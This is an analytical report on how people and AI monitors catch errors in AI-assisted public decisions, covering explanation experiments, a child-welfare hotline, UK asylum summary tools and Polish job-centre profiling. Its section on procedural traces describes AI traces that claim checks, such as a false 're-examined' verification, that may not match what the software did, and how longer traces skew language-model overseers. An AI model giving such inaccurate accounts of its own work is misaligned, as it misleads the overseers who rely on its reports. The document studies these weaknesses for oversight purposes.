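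Some participants received explanations written by ChatGPT, which had not produced the answers. The researchers instructed it to explain why each answer was correct, even if the answer was wrong. Such an explanation can't be faithful, because a different system wrote it to justify the result. The same problem arises if an office asks a chatbot to write reasons for a score that another program calculated.

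Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations performed worse. They scored best with the machine highlights, which they rated least helpful. The experiment's design partly explains this, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and so distrusting it improved scores. Performance also didn't differ significantly between types of explanation, so the experiment doesn't prove that bad explanations are better. But it does show that satisfaction surveys can't replace counting errors.

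### Arguments for and against

The evidence for a better design comes from a study of how people report illegal posts on social media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such content, and users must give reasons. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany go through a simulated feed of 12 posts. Two were illegal, and participants had to choose the provision of German criminal law each broke.

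A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one provision already highlighted, with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both AI groups, the assistance was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. When it was wrong, the group with no provision selected saw stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

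In the next table, choosing a provision other than the one the AI recommended counts as rejecting its advice. For the post where the AI's advice was wrong, only correct answers count as hits. This undercounts hits because it leaves out anyone who rejected the advice but chose another wrong provision.

| Assistance | Correct when AI was wrong | Correct when AI was right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
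| One suggestion with reasons | 46.0% | 86.7% | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| Arguments for and against | 74.0% | 82.0% | 1.56 | 0.14 |

The gain of 28 percentage points is large, and it doesn't come only from people being more willing to reject, since d′ rises as well. However, besides the difference in arguments, only one of the two screens also highlighted an answer, so part of the gain may come from not giving people an answer to start from. An office could try removing the highlight without generating any arguments.

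When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments for and against, compared with 204 with a single suggestion. Accuracy on those posts was 4.7 points lower with the arguments. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study could not establish that the two designs were equally accurate either. If the difference is real, the better design depends on how often the AI errs. With 100 wrong outputs in 1,000, the single suggestion would lead to about 826 correct decisions and the arguments to 812. The arguments would lead to more correct decisions once the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time. An office that cares more about wrong refusals than about wrong grants might still prefer the arguments below that point.

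Better choices did not bring better reasons. Two assessors rated the explanations that participants wrote for their reports and found no reliable difference between the groups. (In their abstract, Sekwenz and colleagues write that conventional explanations can worsen people's reasons, but the results they report don't bear this out.)

### A warning about bias in parole decisions

An explanation can describe flaws in an AI system rather than justify one of its recommendations. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart that showed how strongly an AI was biased against one ethnic group and which facts contributed to the bias. Forty-eight lay participants in the United States, half African-American and half white, made parole decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart.

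The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between a participant's results for the two ethnic groups, whichever group came off worse.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Accuracy gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 60.2% | 26.6 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 59.4% | 16.7 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 59.8% | 11.1 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. Gaps between men and women also narrowed. Of the people participants denied parole, an average of 45% had in fact reoffended when participants had no AI, compared with 63% when they had the chart.

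The unequal numbers of decisions cast doubt on this. Someone who makes eight decisions judges only four people from each ethnic group, so luck alone can produce a large gap in accuracy. For an unbiased participant with a 60% chance of being right about each person, the expected gap is about 27 points after eight decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. The reported gaps also shrink as the number of decisions rises, and they are no larger than these. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers non-significant, but an experiment with equal numbers would be much more convincing.

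The rise from 45% to 63% is also hard to interpret. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so with 60% accuracy, more than half of all denials must have been right in every condition. The 45% is an average of personal scores, and because each person made only eight decisions, one or two denials can change a person's score a lot.

The chart did not help participants recognise wrong recommendations. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not significant. The chart could hardly have helped, because the researchers simulated recommendations that were right half of the time and used random numbers for the bias shown in the charts. The experiment therefore tests how people react to a warning, not whether an accurate warning helps them find errors.

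### Longer accounts of the software's own checks

Newer AI systems often supply a procedural trace, an account of the steps they took, such as "checked the budget" or "verified the sources". This account may not match what the software did. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer traces make errors harder to catch. The overseers were five language models, not people, so the experiment concerns one AI checking another.

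Each of 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several criteria. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. An assistant recommended either Le Sel, which met all three criteria, or Chateau West, which was too expensive. In every task, the overseer could also read evidence against the wrong answer. Here, it was in seven excerpts from customer reviews, one of which complained about an "$80 substandard meal for two".

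The researchers changed only how the recommendation was presented. It came with no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed trace covering every criterion, or a detailed trace that included a statement that the criterion violated by the wrong answer had been re-examined. In half of the trials, each excerpt was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. With two versions of each recommendation and three repetitions, the experiment produced 4,551 usable judgments. The table shows the pooled results without restaurant names.

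| Trace | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false verification | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The models caught nearly every error regardless of trace length, and in 98% of these cases they correctly named the criterion that the recommendation violated. Trace length did affect how many good recommendations they rejected. Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift in response bias (c) with sensitivity (d′) roughly unchanged.

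The false-alarm rates are better evidence for that description than c is. When the hit rate is close to 100%, a handful of judgments can change both c and d′ considerably. The models missed about four errors in 285 with no trace and none with the detailed trace, and this small difference accounts for more than half of the fall in c. The rise in false alarms from 39% to 60% is based on far more judgments. The stable d′ is also weak evidence that traces never affect sensitivity, because the tasks were too easy to reveal much loss.

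As with the three invented reviewers, the remedy depends on this distinction. The models were already catching the errors, so they needed a higher threshold for rejecting or a different presentation, rather than more capability. A stricter overseer could still be worth having if errors were very harmful. The researchers calculated that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the detailed trace is worth using only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

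The models also differed widely. With the longest trace, Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b rejected 96% of the correct recommendations, up from 58% without a trace. The rates for two Anthropic models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases that the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The Alibaba model's confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so an office could not have used that confidence to filter out its mistakes.

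Adding restaurant names to the excerpts helped every model. With the longest trace, names cut the Alibaba model's false alarm rate from 96% to 65%. About 60% of the reasons for false alarms without names were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described, and adding names eliminated this complaint. But in the three models that reacted to traces, false alarms still rose as the traces grew, often because a model counted a criterion as failed when no review confirmed it.

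Nobody has run these tasks with people, and there is reason to doubt that human reviewers would do the same. The models processed every excerpt each time, while many people in the dropout study spent only seconds on an explanation. A person might read "I re-examined the budget evidence" and decide to skip the reviews, in which case the claim would have lowered p in the cost argument. The useful parallel is the label, which, like "March payslip, page 12", identifies what a piece of evidence is about.

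### Why the results differ

One reason is that the tasks differed. The restaurant reviews and the Genghis Khan passage contain the answer, so an explanation can direct the reader to it. In the dropout and parole studies, participants had to predict a future event, so they could not confirm the answer by reading. Benefit offices make both kinds of decision. Staff can check a recorded wage, address or household member against documents, but they cannot do the same for a prediction that someone will commit fraud or stay unemployed.

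Error detection also depends on the type of error. In the content-reporting study, people easily spotted a wrong provision that had nothing to do with the post, even with a conventional explanation. They had most trouble when the wrong provision was close in meaning to the right one, and the arguments for and against helped most in those cases. The payslip total is an error of this second kind, since it is a real amount from the right document. An office that tested its explanations only with obvious errors would overestimate how well they work.

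Explanations can also affect how readily people accept advice and how well they distinguish correct from incorrect answers, known as sensitivity. The texts in the dropout study mainly made newcomers more willing to accept advice. The description of the dot algorithm made people less willing to accept its advice but did not give them a better answer. Sensitivity improved when people saw arguments for and against, though the absence of a suggestion may also have helped. In the earlier experiment on Spanish translations, backtranslation, which gave people a text to compare, improved sensitivity more than a model's verdict on the translation did.

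If some of these effects are positive and others negative, their average over many studies will tend towards zero. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-review that found only nine suitable experiments among hundreds. In those nine, adding explanations to AI advice had no significant effect on performance. That result predates the experiments from 2025 and 2026, and it doesn't mean that every kind of explanation is ineffective.

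No published experiment appears to have varied the language of an explanation while keeping the case the same. The German participants in the content-reporting study had to be fluent in English, and nobody compared them with people who worked in German. The parole study offers a small hint that text can be hard to understand even for people who speak the language. It included only people born and living in the United States, because English speakers elsewhere had struggled with the American descriptions of criminal charges in pilot tests. Reading an explanation in a second language takes more effort, even before the reviewer starts to check it. If reviewers check less when checking takes more effort, those working in a second language should check less often, though how much less is unknown.

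## How public officials respond to wrong advice and explanations

Most participants in the explanation experiments were members of the public judging unfamiliar cases. Officials have seen many similar cases and may be held responsible for the result, so they might be better at spotting bad advice, or just more attached to their own opinions. The evidence about officials comes from Dutch experiments, a software fault at an American child-welfare hotline, and trials in the British asylum system. Only the American case allows a comparison of how staff responded to correct and wrong advice.

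### Police officers and escape routes

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) asked 124 Dutch police officers to imagine helping to seal off the area around a crime. A map showed two places where they could wait for the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The Dutch police were developing a similar system at the time.

The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they expected to be right. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, offenders almost always drive off on a highway, so the place near the highway matched professional judgment and the other did not. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation matched this judgment and whether it came with a reason. The reason given for the highway location was that robbery suspects often flee that way, and the reason for the other was that the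 suspects then could not escape into the neighbouring town. Officers went through up to three scenarios each, which produced 294 responses. The table shows the officers' average trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Against professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matches professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice significantly more, by about 0.4 points, when it matched their own judgment. But even unexplained advice that contradicted it scored above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far when they write that officers only trust advice that confirms what they already thought.

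The reasons had no statistically significant effect on trust. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval: −0.13 to 0.40), so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as that of matching advice. The reasons also gave officers very little to check. Officers already know that robbers often use the highway, and that statement includes no details about these particular robbers.

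The evidence on what officers did with the advice is weaker. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, but this result only just reached statistical significance. In their results, Selten and colleagues don't compare how often officers followed matching and conflicting advice. If matching advice influenced officers only through trust, it would raise the odds of following the recommendation by about 10%.

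### Why trust does not measure error detection

The scenarios involved no real suspects, so neither location was wrong and the experiment has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Selten and colleagues nevertheless conclude that officers can correct faulty AI systems to some extent. Their ability to do so depends on whether their own judgment is right when the software is wrong.

Suppose an officer rejects every recommendation that conflicts with her own first choice and accepts all the others. With only two locations to choose from, she rejects a wrong recommendation exactly when her own first choice is right. The table shows three hypothetical cases.

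| The officer's own choice | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, whatever the software recommends | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Right 50% of the time, like a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time when the software is right, but 30% when it is wrong | 30% | 20% | 0.32 |

She could trust the software equally in all three cases, and be equally inclined to prefer advice she agrees with, yet still be a good safeguard in the first case and a useless one in the second.

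Software and its reviewers may share the same error, which is a serious risk for public offices. Software trained on police records may reproduce a mistaken belief about where burglars go that officers also learned from their colleagues. Selten and colleagues warn that officers will not correct errors that match their own biases. Reviewers can also miss errors without being prejudiced, for example when they and the software rely on the same mistranslated letter.

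### Citizens and civil servants choose a teacher to dismiss

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants acted as members of a Dutch school board. They had to decide which one of three new teachers would not have her contract renewed. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance.

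The teachers' scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 never had the worst written assessment, so anyone who dismissed her was relying on the score rather than the written evidence. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had, but both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

| Participants | Date | Followed an algorithm's score | Followed consultants' score |
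|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

If people had chosen at random, a third of them would have dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, but far fewer did. Citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants alike, while civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants.

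Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias. They tested whether people defer to software more than to a human expert, which is a narrower question than whether people check the software's output enough. Someone who accepted every score from either source without checking it would show no automation bias in this comparison.

The experiments also showed the written assessment that contradicted the score next to it in the same table, so participants had little checking left to do. The housing reviewer has to find the letter in the file, open it and understand it. A person may weigh conflicting evidence sensibly when it is all on one screen but still fail to look for it in a long file, which is what automation bias usually means.

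The overrides also cannot be counted as caught errors, because the task had no correct answer. If the score really was 95% accurate, many participants who overrode it may have dismissed a teacher who would have done well.

### Does a teacher's name change how people use the score?

In the second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether participants were more likely to follow scores that fit an ethnic stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and for others her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis includes only participants of Dutch descent. The table shows how many of them dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

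| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among citizens, the Moroccan surname raised the overall share who dismissed the teacher from 8.6% to 12.3%. The increase was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04) but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.08). The researchers used the one-sided test because they had predicted the direction in advance. Almost all of the increase came from the consultants' scores, where dismissals rose from 12 people to 25. With the algorithm's scores, 23 people dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name and 22 dismissed El Amrani, out of slightly different totals. The gap between the two sources could be due to chance, so these results don't show that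 people are fairer with algorithms. They are also only weak evidence that people follow *algorithms* selectively.

Civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher named El Amrani than the one with a Dutch surname. They took part in the study weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Its software had used nationality to select applications for closer inspection. When asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal.

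Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Consistent with this, the civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm's score about as often as the consultants' score (6.9% and 8.8%). But civil servants may also have given the answers they thought looked best, since they knew the survey panel had links to the government. The citizens took part a year earlier, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of being an official from that of the scandal.

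In the scandal, tax staff manually checked the applications that the software had selected and could ask families for more information. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' individual investigations were discriminatory. These findings don't measure how often reviewers caught errors, but they show that reviewers can fail on a large scale in the same country where survey participants overrode nine out of ten scores.

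### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them software that uses public records to predict how likely the children in a report are to have further trouble, shown as a score from 1 to 20. When the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory. Staff could decide against it only with a supervisor's approval.

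The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero while staff were handling calls, so a family with a history of welfare cases could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had decided up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off.

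Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those wrongly given that label. They therefore rejected 34% of all the labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so they must have rejected slightly below 34% of the correct ones. Staff did tell wrong labels from correct ones, but not very well, with a d′ of at least 0.24, or about 0.3 if a fifth of the labels were wrong.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. If investigating a case counts as rejecting a score that is too low, d′ is about 0.8. The results of the investigations support these decisions, since social workers went on to open a case for more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range. When the correct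 calculation would have produced a mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to investigate the case whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

A wrong score here is one the model would not have produced with the right data, and even the correct score was only a prediction. A family wrongly given a mandatory label may still have deserved an investigation because of what the caller reported. The 57% therefore does not reflect overreliance alone, especially since staff investigated about 45% of all cases.

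De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff managed to depart from the scores. Staff had heard the call, which the software had no access to. They could also open the county's records on the family's welfare contacts, criminal history and other matters, which held the correct values despite the fault. And they had done this work before the software existed, so they knew how to read the records. The researchers could not tell how much each of these contributed, because they analysed past decisions and could not change the conditions one at a time. The study also doesn't show whether people who have only ever worked with the score would do as well.

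The software displayed a score without an explanation. If it had listed the facts behind the score, someone might have noticed a zero where the records showed five earlier cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff might also have trusted the list and stopped consulting the original records.

Staff may not even have noticed the errors. A worker who hears an alarming call about a child and orders an investigation will often make the right decision without asking why the software gave a score of 12. This makes no difference to the child, but a worker who only sets the score aside has no reason to report a fault. Staff can therefore often get individual cases right without the office learning that its software is broken.

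### The Home Office's two asylum tools

In the UK, caseworkers at the Home Office, the interior ministry, decide asylum claims. They read interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and consult official notes on conditions in the applicant's country. In 2024, the ministry tested one AI tool for each task. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the interview. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions about a country by finding and summarising the relevant notes. Neither tool recommends a decision, but both can mislead the caseworker who makes it. The figures in the table come from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

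| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| References to the source | No | Yes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |

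Suppose a summary states that an applicant never reported the threats against him to the police, but in the transcript, at question 112, he says that he did and that the officer laughed. A reference to that question would let the caseworker find the mistake in under a minute. Without one, she has to search the transcript or remember the answer from the interview. The designers left references out to make the pilot technically simpler. Some caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries saved them little time because the references were missing.

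References would help a caseworker check what a summary contains, but they would not reveal omissions. If the summary leaves out the police report, there is no sentence to attach a reference to. The caseworker would have to read the transcript or know the case well to notice that it is missing.

Caseworkers using the policy search tool must open the full country note before they rely on an answer, and the tool's references take them to it. If the tool answers that the police protect women from violent relatives, the caseworker may find that the statement in the note covers only the capital. Users reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

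The survey results make the difference between the tools look larger than it was. Of the 26 people who answered the survey on summaries, six (23%) were not fully confident in the information. For policy search, the Home Office reports a figure of two out of 39 (5%), but this includes only people who said they were not confident. Since 79% said they were confident, about 21% did not, which is close to the figure for summaries. Neither figure measures accuracy, and the evaluation contains no count of how often the policy search tool was wrong.

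### Why the pilot could not measure error detection

Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers received any, and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases without a summary. This was a sensible precaution with an untested tool, and it protected applicants, but it also removed errors that caseworkers would otherwise have had to catch. The pilot therefore can't show how many they would have noticed. A few errors may have got past the specialists, but nobody knows which summaries contained them.

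The Home Office also put a sample of decisions through its usual quality checks. Checkers upheld a similar proportion of decisions with and without the tools, and attributed none of the unsatisfactory decisions in the summary pilot to the tool. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size or the proportions.

Even if faulty summaries had not been removed, this pilot's sample would probably have been too small to detect harm. Suppose checkers normally sustain 90% of decisions, 9% of summaries are faulty, and half of the faulty ones spoil a decision that would otherwise have passed. The share sustained would then fall to about 86%. For an 80% chance of detecting this fall, checkers would need to review about 830 decisions made with the tool and 830 made without it. The comparison group logged only 95 cases. The finding of "no difference" is therefore weak evidence that the summaries are safe,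 and the Home Office recommended a full evaluation after the rollout.

It examined overreliance by interviewing caseworkers. None of them felt that the summary had influenced or could influence their decisions, because it did not replace any stage of the process. But people can't report an error they didn't notice, and someone who had read a wrong summary before the transcript might sincerely believe that they had based their decision on the transcript alone.

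The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Caseworkers may have read just as thoroughly but found information faster, and many described the summary as a refresher. They may also have skipped pages, which an office would want to prevent. The evaluation doesn't show which happened.

### From pilot to daily use

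*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office introduced the policy search tool for all caseworkers in July 2025. The Home Office introduced the summaries on 27 April 2026. A few days earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how it would prevent inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. *Asylum* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) reproduces the answer by Alex Norris, the responsible minister.

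Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks cover interviews and decisions. He did not mention any check of summaries before caseworkers see them, which the specialists had provided in the pilot. Experts were still testing the policy search tool, and caseworkers could report its errors to a dedicated inbox. A similar arrangement for summaries was still "being set out" on the day they went into use.

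An error-reporting inbox contains only the errors that somebody has noticed. If caseworkers miss nine errors out of ten, few messages will arrive and the tool will appear reliable.

Alsherif, who works for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, and Deen object that caseworkers don't have to verify the output against its source. This seems to contradict the minister, but both statements can be true. A caseworker can read the whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing it with the summary line by line. She may well notice a flat contradiction, but she could easily miss a changed date. (The briefing also states that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the summaries, without mentioning that this was six people.)

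### Errors found after the rollout

In October 2026, Open Rights Group published the results of a six-month investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. It reports that the Home Office's own sampling found higher error rates in AI summaries of asylum interviews than the pilot had, and that the ministry's experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed.

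That is a failure rate of 22%. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate was probably between 17% and 28%, well above the 9% in the pilot. But the Home Office has not published the form its checkers used, so "failed" may cover more than "inaccurate or incomplete" did in 2024. The higher rate could come from stricter marking, harder interviews or worse summaries.

The lack of a specialist check matters at least as much as the failure rate. In the pilot, specialists stopped the faulty summaries they found, but in daily use almost all summaries go straight to the caseworker. At a failure rate of 22%, about 220 of every 1,000 summaries that caseworkers receive would be faulty. If caseworkers noticed 60% of the faults, they would still miss about 88. The 60% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real figure. Not all 88 would lead to wrong decisions, because some faults,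 such as a wrong date that nobody disputes, would not affect the decision.

### The dispute over telling applicants

The applicant is well placed to find such faults, since he knows whether he went to the police. He is allowed to correct the record of his interview but, as Illingworth points out, he can't see the summary. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it uses the tools.

Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, argued in March 2026 that the Home Office's use of two AI tools in asylum decisions is probably unlawful. In Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), they stress that both tools write new text instead of just indexing the original, and may leave out crucial information. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes their main conclusion, that procedural fairness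 entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to receive the summaries. They also argue that a caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook evidence she is legally required to consider, or base the decision on a factual mistake.

This is a legal opinion commissioned by a campaign organisation, not a court ruling, and it identifies risks rather than cases in which a faulty summary changed a decision. The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make every decision and that the tools only help them find information in interviews and policy. If every caseworker read the full transcript carefully, a faulty summary would do much less harm. Neither the pilot nor the barristers' opinion provides evidence on whether caseworkers would catch the faults.

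Even if the Home Office disclosed the summaries, many applicants would need a translation or a lawyer to check them, as with any other official notice in English.

The dispute is still open. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a WIRED report that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The inspectorate has not confirmed that it will investigate. In 2025, it described the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools as "varied". The Home Office says it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, but by late October 2026 it had published only its evaluation of the 2024 pilots.

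## Time, authority and incentives in public offices

Reviewers may miss an error because they lack the time, the language or the evidence to detect it. They may also detect an error, such as a mistake in an asylum summary, and let it stand because rejecting the decision would have drawbacks for them or because they have no power to change it.

The office's records show only that a reviewer accepted a wrong decision, not whether the reviewer missed the error or noticed it and was afraid to say so. These problems need different remedies, since a better translation doesn't help a reviewer who already knows that the decision is wrong.

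### Two offices with the same hit rate

Suppose that reviewers in two offices each receive 100 wrong decisions.

| Of 100 wrong decisions, the reviewers | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Open the evidence that shows the error | 50 | 95 |
| Notice the error | 40 | 80 |
| Reject the decision | 36 | 36 |

Both offices have a hit rate of 36%. Northern reviewers act on nine out of ten errors they notice, but half the time they don't open the right document. If they opened it as often as southern reviewers do, they would reject about 68 wrong decisions. Southern reviewers notice 80 errors but let 44 stand. If they acted on the errors they notice as often as northern reviewers do, they would reject 72.

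Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) don't always separate failing to see errors from failing to act on them. Take reviewer A from the first section, who rejected 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones. If A drops the half of these rejections that seem most doubtful, the criterion rises and sensitivity stays about the same. But if A runs out of time on some days and drops half of them at random, the rates fall to 30% and 5%, and d′ falls from 1.53 to 1.12. That is close to the score of reviewer C, who was worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones. A low d′ in an office's records therefore doesn't prove that its reviewers failed to see the errors. To find out, the office would have to ask them what they thought of a decision separately from what they did about it.

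### Five minutes for each jobseeker

Poland's job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. The second group could apply for the widest range of support. The third group, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most regular programmes, and in practice most of its members were offered nothing. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes how counsellors worked with the software.

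The software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records. A counsellor asked the jobseeker the other 16 questions in an interview and matched each reply to a list of standard answers. The software then calculated the jobseeker's group, and the counsellor could accept or change it.

According to early ministry figures, counsellors changed 0.58% of the results, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so this rate comes to one or two changes per caseload.

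Such a low override rate limits the share of errors that counsellors could have corrected. Even if every change they made was justified, they corrected at most 12% of errors at an error rate of 5%, and at most 58% at an error rate of 1%. Nobody knows the true error rate, but staff clearly did not think the software was nearly perfect. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

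Counsellors had little time to notice a problem during the interviews, which lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions because they believed they knew the answers. If a counsellor enters a wrong answer this way, the error is hard to find afterwards, because the software calculates correctly from it and the same counsellor reviews the result.

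Jobseekers could not easily find errors either. The ministry advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire and its standard answers so that people could not manipulate the result, and jobseekers had no procedure for appealing the result. One man told the researchers that the questions had surprised him and he did not know which group he was in.

Language may have made this worse. One question was what people were able or ready to do to improve their chances of getting a job, and the hidden answers included moving house, working shifts and going abroad. Someone who spoke little Polish might be willing to do all three and still answer only "I want to work". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list language skills among the things that influenced how counsellors interpreted answers, but they did not measure the effect.

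### Why counsellors let results stand

To change a result, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. Ministry officials could check them. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Lack of time mainly makes it harder for staff to detect errors, while fear of repercussions discourages them from correcting the errors they find.

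*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it. It found that policy and organisational factors contributed, and that counsellors also worked around the software without openly correcting it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study, distinguished four types of factor that shape oversight. The earlier research and AlgorithmWatch's account include examples that fit each type.

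| Type of factor | Example from the job centres | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry left the final say to staff but also wanted uniform decisions | Staff were unsure how freely they could disagree |
| Organisational | High caseloads and fear of supervisors | Less checking and fewer corrections |
| Professional | Some staff treated the result as final, others as one part of their own diagnosis | Similar cases could end differently |
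| Technological | A required justification and a warning about recorded changes | Accepting was quicker and felt safer |

Training materials also allowed counsellors to change a result when a jobseeker's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This encouraged counsellors to look for dishonest jobseekers rather than faults in the software.

One such fault was in the list of 22 obstacles to finding work, which included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was having no address. Staff could also make sure that a homeless person was placed in the third group whatever the score. Counsellors who chose answers to get a particular result could influence the outcome without appearing in the override statistics. This might help a jobseeker whom the software would have misclassified, or deny support to someone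 the counsellor had given up on.

Job centres also had a financial reason to be selective. Those with better results received extra funds, which they could distribute to staff as bonuses, and staff tended to offer programmes to the more promising candidates. A counsellor who noticed that the software had wrongly put a hard-to-place woman in the third group would therefore have had little to gain from moving her to the second. This last point is an inference, because the research doesn't link bonuses to individual overrides.

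The Polish evidence is good on working conditions but much weaker on how much each one mattered. High caseloads, surveillance and the written justification were all present at once, and nobody removed one to see whether overrides rose. The system ended because Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data it used, rather than because of its poor oversight.

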